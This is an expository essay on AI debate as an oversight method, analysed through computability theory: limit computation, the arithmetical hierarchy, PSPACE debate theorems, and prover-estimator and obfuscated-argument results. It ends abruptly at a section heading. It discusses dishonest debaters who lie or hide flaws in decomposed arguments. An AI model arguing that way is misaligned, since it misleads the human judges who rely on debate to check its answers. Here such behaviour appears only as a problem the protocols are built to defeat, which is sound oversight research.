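# What debate between AI systems can decide about questions settled only in the limit

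## Background: questions settled in the limit, and debate as a way to check answers

AI debate is a method for checking the answers of AI systems that know more than the people who supervise them. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone picks the winner. Researchers have proved theorems about when the side defending the truth can win, and those theorems concern computations that finish. Computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot work out, also deals with a wider class of questions. For these, a program can guess the answer, revise its guess, and eventually settle on the right answer for good, but an observer may never be able to tell that the last revision has happened. Whether debate helps with such questions depends on what the judge may assume about how often, or how late, the guess changes.

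### Deciding a question and guessing at it

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program finishes on every input and gives the correct answer. "Is this number prime?" is decidable. The standard example of an undecidable question is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* sets out in full the short proof that no program decides the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. Then we could write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when run on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "yes" and stops if H outputs "no". Suppose D is then run on its own text. If D stops, H output "no", and if D runs forever, H output "yes". H is wrong in both cases,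 so no such program exists.

Anyone who runs a program that halts will eventually see it halt, though, while watching a program run cannot, in general, establish that it never will. One policy is therefore to answer "no" while the program is running and switch to "yes" if it halts. This policy gives the wrong answer for a while on programs that halt, but for every program it eventually settles on the right answer.

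Limit computation generalises this policy. A guess function is a program g(x,s) that takes an input x and a stage s = 0, 1, 2, … and always finishes with a provisional yes or no. A question is limit-computable if it has a guess function that finally settles on the true answer for every input:

answer(x) = lim g(x,s) as s → ∞.

Since the only possible values are yes and no, the limit exists exactly when the guesses stay the same from some stage on. A mind change, a term from learning theory, is a stage at which the guess differs from the previous one. The settling stage is the first stage after which the guess never changes (logicians call it the least modulus of convergence). The halting policy has at most one mind change, and its settling stage is the step at which the program stops, or 0 if the program runs forever.

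Every input to a limit-computable question has a settling stage, but if the question is undecidable, no program can compute that stage or even an upper bound on it. Dartmouth's lecture notes *The Limit Lemma* (2022) point out that anyone who knows a sufficient waiting time can use it, together with the guess function, to compute the answer. A program that computed either one would supply such a waiting time, so the question would be decidable.

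### The limit lemma

A program answering a limit-computable question may be wrong for a while before it settles on the right answer. Joseph Shoenfield's limit lemma, from 1959, establishes that these are exactly the questions a program could decide if it had a halting oracle. An oracle, a notion introduced by Alan Turing, is an imaginary component that answers every question of some fixed kind in a single step, and a halting oracle answers whether any given program eventually stops. Logicians call this class of questions Δ2, a classification based on how many quantifiers it takes to state them.

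One half of the equivalence with oracles is that a halting oracle lets us compute any answer that is settled in the limit. "Will the guess on x change at any stage from s onwards?" is a halting question, because a program can run through those stages and stop at the first change. We can therefore ask the oracle this question for s = 0, then s = 1, and so on. Because the guess settles, the oracle eventually answers "no", and the guess at that stage is the true answer.

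Conversely, suppose a program decides the question using the oracle. We can imitate it without the oracle. At stage s, we run the program for s steps, and whenever it queries whether some program p halts, we answer "yes" if p has halted within s steps and "no" otherwise. We guess the program's output if it finishes, and "no" if it doesn't. Some answers at early stages may be false. But the run with the true oracle finishes, so it makes only finitely many queries. Once s is large enough, the run has time to finish, and every queried program that ever halts has done so within s steps. The imitation then matches the true run, and the guess is right.

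Two papers printed back to back in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* used this mathematics to give an account of inquiry. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) asked which questions a procedure can decide if it may change its answer finitely often and nobody need be able to tell when it has finished. They are exactly the Δ2 questions. Putnam described them as decidable by "empirical" means, in the sense that someone who always believes the latest answer will make finitely many mistakes and then be right, though "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". He also characterised the questions for which a fixed number of changes is enough.

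The other paper was Gold's *Limiting recursion* (1965). Gold considered infinitely long decision procedures that each produce an endless sequence of guesses, and called a problem solved in the limit if all the guesses after some finite point are correct and the same. He applied the idea to functions as well as yes-or-no questions, and to identifying an unknown object from a growing stock of evidence, which became the starting point for a theory of learning. According to Terwijn (2002), in *Learning and Computing in the Limit*, Gold seems not to have known of Shoenfield's earlier work. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) still uses the lemma as its main tool for working out which statistical hypotheses a test can sort correctly as data keep arriving.

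### Ranking questions by their quantifiers

Δ2 is a level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks questions by the alternating "there is" and "for all" quantifiers that must be put in front of a program-checkable condition to state them.

- **Σ1**, one "there is": does this program halt on this input? There is a number of steps after which it has stopped.
- **Π1**, one "for all": does this program run forever on this input? For all numbers of steps, it is still running.
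- **Σ2**, "there is" followed by "for all": does this program halt on only finitely many inputs? There is a bound such that, for all larger inputs and all running times, the program has not halted.
- **Π2**, "for all" followed by "there is": does this program halt on every input? For all inputs there is a number of steps after which it has stopped.

A Δ2 question is one that has both a Σ2 and a Π2 formulation. A limit-computable question has both because its guesses eventually settle. The answer is then yes exactly when there is a stage from which all guesses are yes (the Σ2 form), and also exactly when every stage has a later one at which the guess is yes (the Π2 form). When the guesses never settle, the second statement can be true while the first is false.

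Every Σ1 or Π1 question is therefore also Δ2, and the halting policy (or its mirror image, which starts from "runs forever") is a guess function for it. The Σ2 and Π2 examples in the list lie outside Δ2, so any guess function for either of them fails on some input, by settling on the wrong answer or by never settling. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, showed that finitely many nested limits are enough to reach each level of the hierarchy, but a judge with a finite amount of time cannot observe even one limit.

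### A program that raises alarms

Suppose a program, such as monitoring software on a server, runs forever and can raise at most one alarm at each step. The question is whether the total number of alarms over the whole run is odd.

The obvious guess at stage s is the parity of the number of alarms so far. Each alarm flips the parity, so a mind change happens at each alarm and at no other time. For example, if the program raises alarms only at steps 3, 40 and 1000, the guess changes three times and stays odd from step 1000 on.

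| Steps | Alarms so far | Guess: is the total odd? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | no |
| 3 to 39 | 1 | yes |
| 40 to 999 | 2 | no |
| 1000 onwards | 3 | yes |

The true answer is yes, and the settling stage is 1000. How hard the question is in general depends on what we can assume about the alarms, and we distinguish three cases.

In the first, the number of alarms has a known maximum, which limits how many times the guess can change but not when. If a reliable source guarantees at most three alarms, an observer who sees the third at step 1000 can settle the question at that step. An observer who has seen only two cannot, however long ago the second came, because a third could still follow. Even with a maximum of one alarm, a short derivation from the definitions shows that the question is undecidable. Take any program p and build a monitor that runs p and raises its single alarm if p halts.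 The number of alarms is odd exactly when p halts, so a program that could decide parity for such monitors would solve the halting problem.

In the second case, we are promised only that the number of alarms is finite. The total is then odd or even, and the running parity eventually settles on the right answer. (Strictly, the definition of limit-computable requires the guess to settle on every input, so here the inputs are only the programs with finitely many alarms.) No finite record can confirm or refute the promise, because the alarms could stop for good after sounding ten thousand times in the first ten thousand steps, or resume after a long silence and recur forever.

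Without a promise, the question may have no answer. If a program raises an alarm at every tenth step, the alarms have no finite total and the running parity alternates forever. We could instead ask whether the number of alarms is finite and odd, but this brings in the harder question of whether the number is finite. That is a Σ2 question, since it asks whether there is a step such that no alarm occurs at any later step. No guess function settles it, which is a standard fact with a direct proof.

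Suppose g were such a guess function, with "yes" meaning "finitely many". Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 lets a program use its own text, so there is a program x that computes g(x,s) in each round s and raises an alarm if and only if the result is "yes". If the guesses about x settle on "yes", x raises an alarm in every round from then on, so there are infinitely many alarms and "yes" is wrong. If they settle on "no", the alarms stop, so there are only finitely many and "no" is wrong.

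Deciding whether a program raises a finite and odd number of alarms is no easier than deciding whether it raises finitely many. For any program, we can build another that raises one alarm at the start and then two for each alarm of the original. If the new total is finite, it is always odd, so it is "finite and odd" exactly when the original program raises finitely many alarms.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner, which makes the debate a zero-sum game. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice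 proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with each statement, much as the output of a guess function does, so Irving and colleagues end the debate when one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind again and resigns, not when the judge feels ready to decide. This rule works here because the debaters eventually run out of arguments that could change the judge's mind.

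Debate is meant to ensure that the honest side can always win. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) divide this aim into two requirements, both of which must hold whatever the opponent does. If the claim under debate is correct, the debater defending it can win by arguing honestly, and if it is incorrect, the debater attacking it can win with overwhelming probability. An honest strategy is a way of arguing that achieves this. In their protocol, the debaters break the claim into smaller and smaller parts down to a fixed depth, and a human then judges the one part that remains. How well real judges do is an empirical question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, with weighted voting among several judges, human accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, while weaker language models gained nothing comparable in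 most settings and sometimes did worse.

A judge who answers the alarm question at step 500 sees alarms at steps 3 and 40, then 460 steps of silence. The judge rules that the total is even, which is false because a third alarm comes later. The judge read the log correctly, but the log contains no sign of that alarm. A second program could have produced the same log and then stayed silent forever, and for that program the ruling would be correct. Any judge who uses only the log must rule the same way on both programs, and so must be wrong about one of them. Waiting until step 5000 would give the right answer for the program with three alarms, but the same problem would arise for another pair of programs whose logs first differ at step 5001.

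## What the proved results about debate cover: computations that finish

The judge in the last example had to rule while the program was still running. Suppose we ask instead whether the number of alarms in the first 1024 steps is odd. This question is decidable, since anyone with enough time can run those steps and count the alarms. With debate, even a judge who has time to run only one step can reach the right answer.

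### Narrowing a dispute to one step

The program raises alarms at steps 3, 40 and 1000, so the count after 1024 steps is three and the true answer is yes. Suppose Alice answers no and claims a count of two. She has to describe the program's complete state after step 1024, meaning the contents of its memory and a running count of alarms. Bob, who has run the program, disputes her description. In each round Alice describes the state at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, Bob picks a half that contains an error, and they continue with that half. The debate might go like this:

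| Round | Midpoint (step) | Alice's count | True count | Stretch Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 2 | 2 | 512 to 1024 |
| 2 | 768 | 2 | 2 | 768 to 1024 |
| 3 | 896 | 2 | 2 | 896 to 1024 |
| 4 | 960 | 2 | 2 | 960 to 1024 |
| 5 | 992 | 2 | 2 | 992 to 1024 |
| 6 | 1008 | 2 | 3 | 992 to 1008 |
| 7 | 1000 | 2 | 3 | 992 to 1000 |
| 8 | 996 | 2 | 2 | 996 to 1000 |
| 9 | 998 | 2 | 2 | 998 to 1000 |
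| 10 | 999 | 2 | 2 | 999 to 1000 |

Only step 1000 is left, and Alice is committed to the claim that it raises no alarm. The judge runs that step from the state she gave for step 999, sees the alarm and rules for Bob. Alice has described eleven states, Bob has made ten choices, and the judge has run one step instead of 1024. Doubling the length of the computation adds one round, so 60 rounds are enough for more than a billion billion steps.

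Moving the lie to the other half would not help Alice. If she had admitted to three alarms by step 1008, she would have had to claim that the count later fell to two. Whenever her claim about a stretch is false, her claim about at least one of its halves is also false, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. If her first claim is true, she can describe every midpoint truthfully, and the last step will pass the check whichever halves Bob picks.

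The game only works for a computation that has a last step, because Alice starts by describing the state after that step and then describes the state halfway to it. She can't do either when the question is how many alarms occur over an endless run, which has no last step and no halfway point.

### Debate and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues used this halving game to illustrate a more general theorem. They replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time is at most some fixed power of the length of the question q. Which questions debate can settle then depends on the number of moves.

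With no moves, H answers alone, and the questions it can answer form the class P. If Alice makes one statement x, she can win exactly when there is an x that H accepts. This gives NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check once someone supplies the right evidence. If Bob may reply with a statement y, Alice can win exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which gives the class Σ2P. A fixed number n of alternating moves gives ΣnP, the nth level of what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, which contains every question that a program can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

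The proof is short because it relies mostly on a textbook theorem. For every PSPACE question there is a polynomial-time H and a polynomial number of moves such that the answer is yes exactly when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1. This formula describes a game in which Alice chooses the "there is" (∃) values and Bob chooses the "for all" (∀) values. Alice has a winning strategy if the formula is true; otherwise Bob does.

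The notation resembles that of the arithmetical hierarchy, and the quantifiers alternate in the same way. But in Σ2P, x and y are strings whose maximum length depends on the question, whereas in Σ2 they are arbitrary natural numbers. A program can in principle try every string up to a given length, so every question in PSPACE is decidable, however slowly. The theorem therefore depends on bounding both the length of each message and the number of moves.

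### Honest debaters with limited time

Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In the halving game for an exponentially long computation, the honest debater has to know the computation's state at the midpoint, which can require simulating an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) looked for protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem.

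Their definition is the standard one for what it means for debate to work. Let L be the set of inputs for which the true answer is yes. A protocol consists of two debaters A and B and a judge V, all of them programs that can consult an oracle representing human judgement. A and B run within a time limit P_time. V runs within a time limit V_time and puts at most q questions to the oracle. For fixed numbers c and s with 1 ≥ c > ½ > s ≥ 0, the protocol decides L if it meets two conditions:

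- Completeness: if x is in L, then for every opponent B′, V outputs "yes" with probability at least c in the debate between A and B′.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, then for every opponent A′, V outputs "yes" with probability at most s in the debate between A′ and B.

The opponents A′ and B′ may use unlimited time, while the honest A and B must finish within P_time. When c = 1 and s = 0, the honest side always wins.

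Their first theorem covers any question that a program can decide in T steps using S units of memory. The halving game settles such a question with O(T log T) work by the honest debater, O(S log T) work by the judge and a constant number of oracle queries. (O notation gives the growth rate, ignoring constant factors.) Cross-examination, which allows separate copies of a debater to be questioned without communicating with each other, reduces the judge's work further. In that version, Alice writes out all T steps, Bob points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge reads only what is needed to check it.

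A third theorem allows for human raters who don't always agree, so that the oracle's answers are random. An error of about 1/T in the probabilities at each of T steps can then add up to a large error in the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is K-Lipschitz, which means that if no oracle probability changes by more than δ, the probability of a final "yes" changes by less than Kδ. In each round Alice announces the probability that the next bit is 1, and the debaters jointly generate the random number that determines the bit. Bob can stop the debate at any round, and the judge then samples human judgements to check the probability Alice announced there. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and the number of queries grows as K² and does not depend on T. But with the constants printed in the protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million samples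 at the one disputed step.

The rules of both the transcript game and the random version include T. If Bob never stops the random version, the judge's verdict is the bit at step T. This bit is the computation's output, and it exists only if the computation has a final step.

### Why human judgement is an oracle

One untrusted prover is enough for PSPACE if the judge may toss coins. Adi Shamir proved this theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, in 1992. A second debater may still be needed when a computation relies on human judgement, because Shamir's proof rewrites the computation as algebra, which requires access to its inner workings. We have no source code for human judgement and can only ask a person a question and record the answer, as we would with an oracle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore models AI systems as performing computations in which humans can judge each step.

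In complexity theory, a result relativises if it stays true whenever everyone involved receives the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because it is false for some oracles. The halving game does, because a single step of a computation contains at most one oracle query, and the judge can put that query to a person. This is a good reason to prefer relativising results when the oracle is human judgement. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson and colleagues, 2026) may give a second reason, since it proposes relativisation as a proxy for how efficient a prover can be.

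Single-prover methods can still work when the oracle has helpful structure, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols for two such cases. In one, the output stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. In the other, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The motivation is the fair complaint that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which tells the truth.

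These theorems treat human judgement as an oracle, which is correct by definition. The "true answer" is whatever the computation outputs when it uses those judgements, so a consistent human error counts as correct, and the honest debater defends the answer it leads to.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires someone who can write out the complete argument. A recursive approach takes less work. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, the debaters pick one, she divides that one, and so on. But she can divide an easy question into hard ones. Suppose x is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims x is prime. She splits the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows x is not prime, so both know one of her subclaims is false. But finding the false one means factoring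 x, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes Bob's task so that he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice proposes q subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. If she is right about the direction of his error, she earns a reward proportional to its size. If exactly one subclaim is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 1/q probability of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q, so she gains little.

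This also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can attack a good argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. The protocol therefore requires her argument to be stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every probability distribution over the answers to the subclaims, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities in this definition, and its main theorem was wrong. The July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's individual probability of error.

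Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to change sides to reverse the majority. The probability that the conclusion is wrong is therefore at most 4ε, so ρ = 4. If the claim instead requires all q subclaims to be true, one error is enough to overturn it, so ρ = q.

The main theorem concerns a decomposition of fixed depth d. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her decomposition is ρ-stable, each with probability at least 1 − γ over the choice of input, then with probability at least 1 − 2γ she has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. In the other direction, for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

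P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η > 0 can be as small as we like, but Bob's work grows as 1/η² and as 2^(3q), so q has to stay small. Stability is needed only for honest arguments to succeed. A true claim with no stable decomposition may lose, but an unstable argument does not help a dishonest Alice.

The proof that an honest Alice wins works back from the last round. Bob can deny her claims at every level, but at the last level a human judges the subclaim directly. The available reward grows by a factor of ρ at each level, so what Alice gains when Bob's estimates finally match the truth outweighs her earlier losses. If the decomposition never ended, Bob's estimates would never have to match the truth, and Alice could not count on that gain.

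### Guarantees for every question

Prover-estimator debate limits a dishonest Alice only on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on hers. Li and colleagues removed both weaknesses for the same class of stable problems. In their protocol, Alice proposes subclaims and an answer to each. Bob then computes the fractional block sensitivity of her conclusion, which measures how sensitive it is to errors in those answers and is equivalent to the ρ of the stability condition. If it exceeds the permitted ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to a weight that the same computation gives it.

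The weights add up to at most ρ. If reversing a set of answers would reverse the conclusion, the weights in that set add up to at least 1. If Alice's conclusion is false, the answers she got wrong form such a set, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he has a probability of at least ρ^(−d) of reaching a false claim at the bottom, where the human judge sees it. Repeating the debate about ρ^d log n times, where n is the length of the question, makes it very unlikely that a lie goes undetected.

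If each claim has 99 studies, two thirds of them supporting it, and the depth is three, a complete check would cover 970,299 bottom-level claims. A single debate would catch a lie with probability at least 1/64. If only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim, one error is enough to reverse the majority, so ρ is 50 and random checking saves much less work.

The theorem implies that the halving game does badly under these rules. A claim about a stretch of steps is true only if the claims about both its halves are true, so ρ = 2, and 1024 steps give ten levels. Bob picks a half at each level by tossing a coin, so he finds a single hidden error with probability 1/1024. He did far better in the original game because he had run the program and knew which half to pick. The new protocol is for debaters who understand the structure of an argument but can't tell which part of it is false.

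Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. Suppose every level has sensitivity at least ρ and all the bottom-level questions are different. Then Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgements to be right with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε < ½. With fewer, there is some set of bottom-level answers that they are unlikely to examine and whose reversal would reverse the top claim.

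### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits of the input and transcript that a judge needs to read to always rule correctly when the debaters are all-powerful.

If a circuit with s logic gates computes the function, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes down the number of a gate whose claimed output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂(s) bits, then the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, which take one bit each. For a circuit with about a million gates, this is 23 bits.

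The same trick works on the judge's calculation. Alice writes out what the judge would have computed, and Bob points to an error in it. This leads to the main theorem, that the functions of n-bit inputs with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of advice that may depend on the input's length but not on its content.

When the answer depends on all n input bits, no judge can read many fewer bits than this. If a judge reads ℓ bits one at a time, choosing each based on the values of the earlier ones, there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions the judge could ever look at, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. The definition fixes the number of rounds in advance, and a related argument shows that such a debate never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds.

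### Reaching every decidable question

PSPACE is a small part of what programs can decide, but researchers have found several ways to remove the limits on memory and message length.

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) shows that two relatives of debate, amplification and market making, can settle every decidable question if messages can contain pointers, which are short references to stored text of any length. In amplification, a person answers questions by putting further questions to a model trained to imitate the person's answers. In market making, a model learns to predict the judge's final opinion. With pointers, the person in amplification receives a pointer to the current state of a computation, carries out one step, and asks the model for the result of continuing from the new state.

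Hubinger proves that the answers are correct by induction on the number of steps left before the program stops. If the program stops at the next step, the person can see the result. If it has k steps left, the answer is correct because the answer with k − 1 steps left is correct. For a program that never stops, the induction has no base case. The only constraint is that the answer for each state must match the answer for the next one, which is true if every answer is "accept" and also if every answer is "reject".

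Pointers reduce the judge's work but not the work of the systems that prepare the text. Irving comments that the provers may have to do unbounded work in the background while the judge's work stays bounded by a fixed polynomial. He adds that when two provers compete, a malicious one can't force an honest one to do significantly more work than an honest case would require.

Yakaryılmaz, Say and Demirci (2014), in *Debates with small transparent quantum verifiers*, proved that two debaters can settle every decidable question before a judge with two quantum bits and a fixed amount of ordinary memory, however long the question. The probability of error can be made as small as we like. Both debaters recite the complete history of the computation. If one lies, their accounts must differ somewhere, and at the first difference the judge tosses a coin to decide whom to follow. The judge uses the quantum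 bits to compare each state with the next, and usually tells both debaters to start again. A liar is much more likely to lose through a false step than to win through a false ending. Without randomness or quantum bits, a judge with constant memory who hears a fully public debate can settle only the regular languages, which such a judge can decide without debaters.

Whether a judge can go beyond decidable questions depends on how we count debates that never end. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz (2018), in *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates*, cite earlier results showing that a constant-memory judge who questions two competing provers separately can settle every decidable question and stop with probability 1. The method extends to every Σ1 question, including the halting problem, if the judge may run forever when the true answer is no. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information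 Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, distinguishes weak error, which ignores endless runs when the true answer is no, from strong error, which counts them as failures. A weak-error result for the halting problem is modest, because a judge with enough memory can achieve it without any debaters by running the program and accepting if it stops.

### Why a debate that always ends cannot go further

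A large class of debates can settle only decidable questions. Suppose the judge is a program that makes no random choices, the debaters send symbols from a fixed finite alphabet, and the judge reaches a verdict after finitely many symbols, whatever the debaters send. If the debater defending the true answer has a winning strategy on every input, the question is decidable. This result follows in a few steps from a standard fact about trees.

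To prove this, we fix an input and draw the tree of all possible debates on it. Each point in the tree is a sequence of symbols sent so far, with one branch for every possible next symbol, and a path ends when the judge rules. By König's lemma, an infinite tree in which every point has finitely many branches contains an infinite path. (At least one branch from the root of such a tree leads to infinitely many points. We follow it to the next point, where the same is true, and so on forever.) An infinite path would be a debate that never ends, which we have ruled out, so the tree is finite.

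A program can build the whole tree by simulating the judge on every sequence of symbols until no unfinished debates remain. It needs no advance estimate of how long this will take. It then works backwards from the verdicts. At a point where Alice moves, she can force a win if at least one of her moves leads to a point from which she can still force one, and the same rule applies to Bob. At the root, this procedure identifies the debater who can force a win. That debater is defending the true answer, so the program has decided the question.

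The argument does not depend on how capable the debaters are. It holds even if their winning strategies are impossible to compute and they know everything the program will ever do. If the judge consults an oracle, the same proof shows that the question is decidable with that oracle, so any further power comes from the oracle rather than the debate.

Letting the judge toss coins doesn't raise the limit, provided that the judge's probabilities are computable, the honest debater wins with probability at least 2/3, and an endless debate does not count as a win. The proof applies König's lemma again, to the opponent's strategies. Suppose that for every time t some opponent could keep the honest debater's probability of having won by time t at or below ½. The lemma would then give a single opponent who does so for every t, and the honest debater's overall probability of winning would be at most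 ½, contradicting the assumed 2/3. A program can therefore try t = 1, 2, 3, … until it finds a strategy that wins by time t with probability above ½ against every opponent. Only the honest side can have such a strategy, so finding one answers the question. The probabilities must be computable because, as Yakaryılmaz and colleagues note, if the numbers built into the judge's quantum operations may be uncomputable, every question has such debates, even when the judge listens to only one side.

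The limit excludes even the easiest version of the alarm question. When a program is guaranteed to raise at most one alarm, it is still undecidable whether the number of alarms is odd, so no debate of this kind can settle it. If Alice may send any natural number as a single message, one move is enough. She names the step at which the alarm sounds, and the judge runs the program up to that step and checks whether it does. Every such debate ends, but the alphabet is infinite. If she has to spell the number out digit by digit, the alphabet is finite, but a dishonest Alice can keep adding digits forever, so the judge never rules.

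## What debate could decide if the debaters knew the whole future

If Alice may send any natural number as a single message, debate can settle some questions that no program can decide, because a program can no longer build the whole tree of possible debates. We can find out which questions debate could settle by assuming that both debaters know everything the program will ever do, so that only the rules of the debate limit them.

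### Naming a stage

Take a limit-computable question with guess function g, and an input x. Alice defends the answer yes and Bob defends no. The game has two moves:

1. Alice names a stage s.
2. Bob names a stage t, no earlier than s.

The judge computes g(x,t). Alice wins if the result is yes, and Bob wins if it is no.

The honest side can always win, which follows directly from the definitions. If the true answer is yes, Alice names the stage s at which the guess settles. The guess is yes from then on, so Bob loses whichever t he picks. If the true answer is no, then however late Alice's s is, the guess has settled on no by some stage at or after s, and Bob wins by naming that stage as t.

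In the running example, the program raises alarms at steps 3, 40 and 1000, and the question is whether the total is odd. The total is three, so the answer is yes and Alice is the honest debater. If she names 5, when the count is one, Bob names 41, when the count is two, and she loses. If she names 1000 or any later number, the count is three at every stage Bob may choose, and she wins. If the program had stopped after two alarms, the answer would have been no, and Bob could have won by replying to any s with the larger of s and 40.

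The judge checks a single stage, which may be very late. Computing g(x,t) takes finitely many steps, so the halving game from the previous section can reduce that work too. But the result means little unless both debaters play well. A "yes" at stage t is evidence about the endless run only if Bob would have found a "no" had there been one.

The same game settles some questions that no guess function can. Suppose we ask whether a program raises only finitely many alarms. Alice names a step and claims that no alarms come after it, Bob names a later step, and the judge checks for an alarm at Bob's step. If the alarms stop, Alice can win, and if they go on forever, Bob can always find another one. This works for every Σ2 question. If Bob moves first, the game covers every Π2 question instead.

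For a limit-computable question, the debate gives the right answer whichever debater names a number first, because the guess eventually settles. If the guess never settles, the debater who names the second number wins. For example, if an alarm sounds at every tenth step, the parity of the alarm count alternates forever, so the second debater can pick a stage where the parity favors them. If a judge watched perfect debaters play in both orders and the first mover lost each time, the judge could conclude that the guess has no limit.

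### More moves, and debates of no fixed length

A third move lets the debaters argue whether a program halts on all but finitely many inputs. Alice names a bound, Bob names an input above it, and Alice names the number of steps the program needs to halt on that input. The judge runs the program for that many steps.

In general, let R be a condition that a program can check, and let Alice and Bob take turns naming k numbers, starting with Alice. She has a winning strategy exactly when

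∃n₁ ∀n₂ ∃n₃ … R(x, n₁, …, n_k)

is true. At each of her turns she needs one number from which she can still win, and at each of Bob's turns she must be able to win against every number he might name. If the formula is false, its negation swaps the quantifiers and describes a winning strategy for Bob. Games of k moves therefore settle exactly the questions at level k of the arithmetical hierarchy: Σk if Alice starts and Πk if Bob does. This is the unbounded counterpart of Irving and colleagues' result about the polynomial hierarchy. As the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy are all different, every extra move adds new questions.

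We can also let the length of the debate depend on the input, for example when the question is whether a given statement of arithmetic is true. A statement with n alternating quantifiers needs n moves. Every debate ends, but no fixed number of moves is enough for all statements, and the question lies outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

If we require only that every debate ends after finitely many moves, we reach the hyperarithmetical questions. To define them, start with a halting oracle. Programs that use this oracle may themselves halt or run forever, and a second oracle can answer that question about them, then a third, and so on. Finitely many repetitions give the arithmetical hierarchy. The hyperarithmetical questions are those we can answer by continuing past all the finite repetitions, along any well-ordering that a program can compute. (A well-ordering is an ordering with no endless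 descending list.)

*Complexity of winning strategies* (Blass, 1972) describes a game that works much like a debate. One player asks whether a number n belongs to a hyperarithmetical set, and the other answers. Each player then has to produce a descending list, one element at a time, in an ordering that depends on n and on the answer. A program can check every step, and the first player who cannot continue loses. The player on the wrong side always has a well-ordering, so their list may be long but must eventually end. The other player's ordering is not a well-ordering, so that player can continue forever. Blass also proved that for any game with computable rules that always ends, the table showing who can win from each position is hyperarithmetical, so debates of this kind can decide membership in hyperarithmetical sets and no others.

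If we also allow endless debates and award them to Bob, debate can decide even more questions. In *Gδσ-games and generalized computation*, Welch cites a theorem of Moschovakis and Svenonius that such games can decide the Π¹₁ questions, which are stated with a "for all" over infinite sequences of numbers. But a judge would have to wait forever before awarding an endless debate to Bob.

Reaching the hyperarithmetical questions takes both large numbers and unlimited length. Logicians have measured the contribution of each by asking how strong the axioms must be to prove that one player always has a winning strategy. Aguilera and Kouptchinsky (2025), in *Binary Choice Games and Arithmetical Comprehension*, added a new case to three known ones:

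| Moves allowed | Length | Axioms needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | any finite length | WKL₀: every infinite tree of 0s and 1s has an infinite path |
| any number | fixed, at least three moves | ACA₀: every set definable with number quantifiers exists |
| any number, but at most two legal choices per turn | any finite length | ACA₀ |
| any number | any finite length | ATR₀: such definitions can be repeated along any well-ordering |

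The third row is their new result. Two choices per turn is richer than a choice between 0 and 1 because the legal numbers may be arbitrarily large. A judge can check whether a proposed move is legal without being able to list the legal moves. The same is true of the debate about a single alarm, where at most one number can win for Alice and the judge doesn't know how large it is.

### Who needs to know the future

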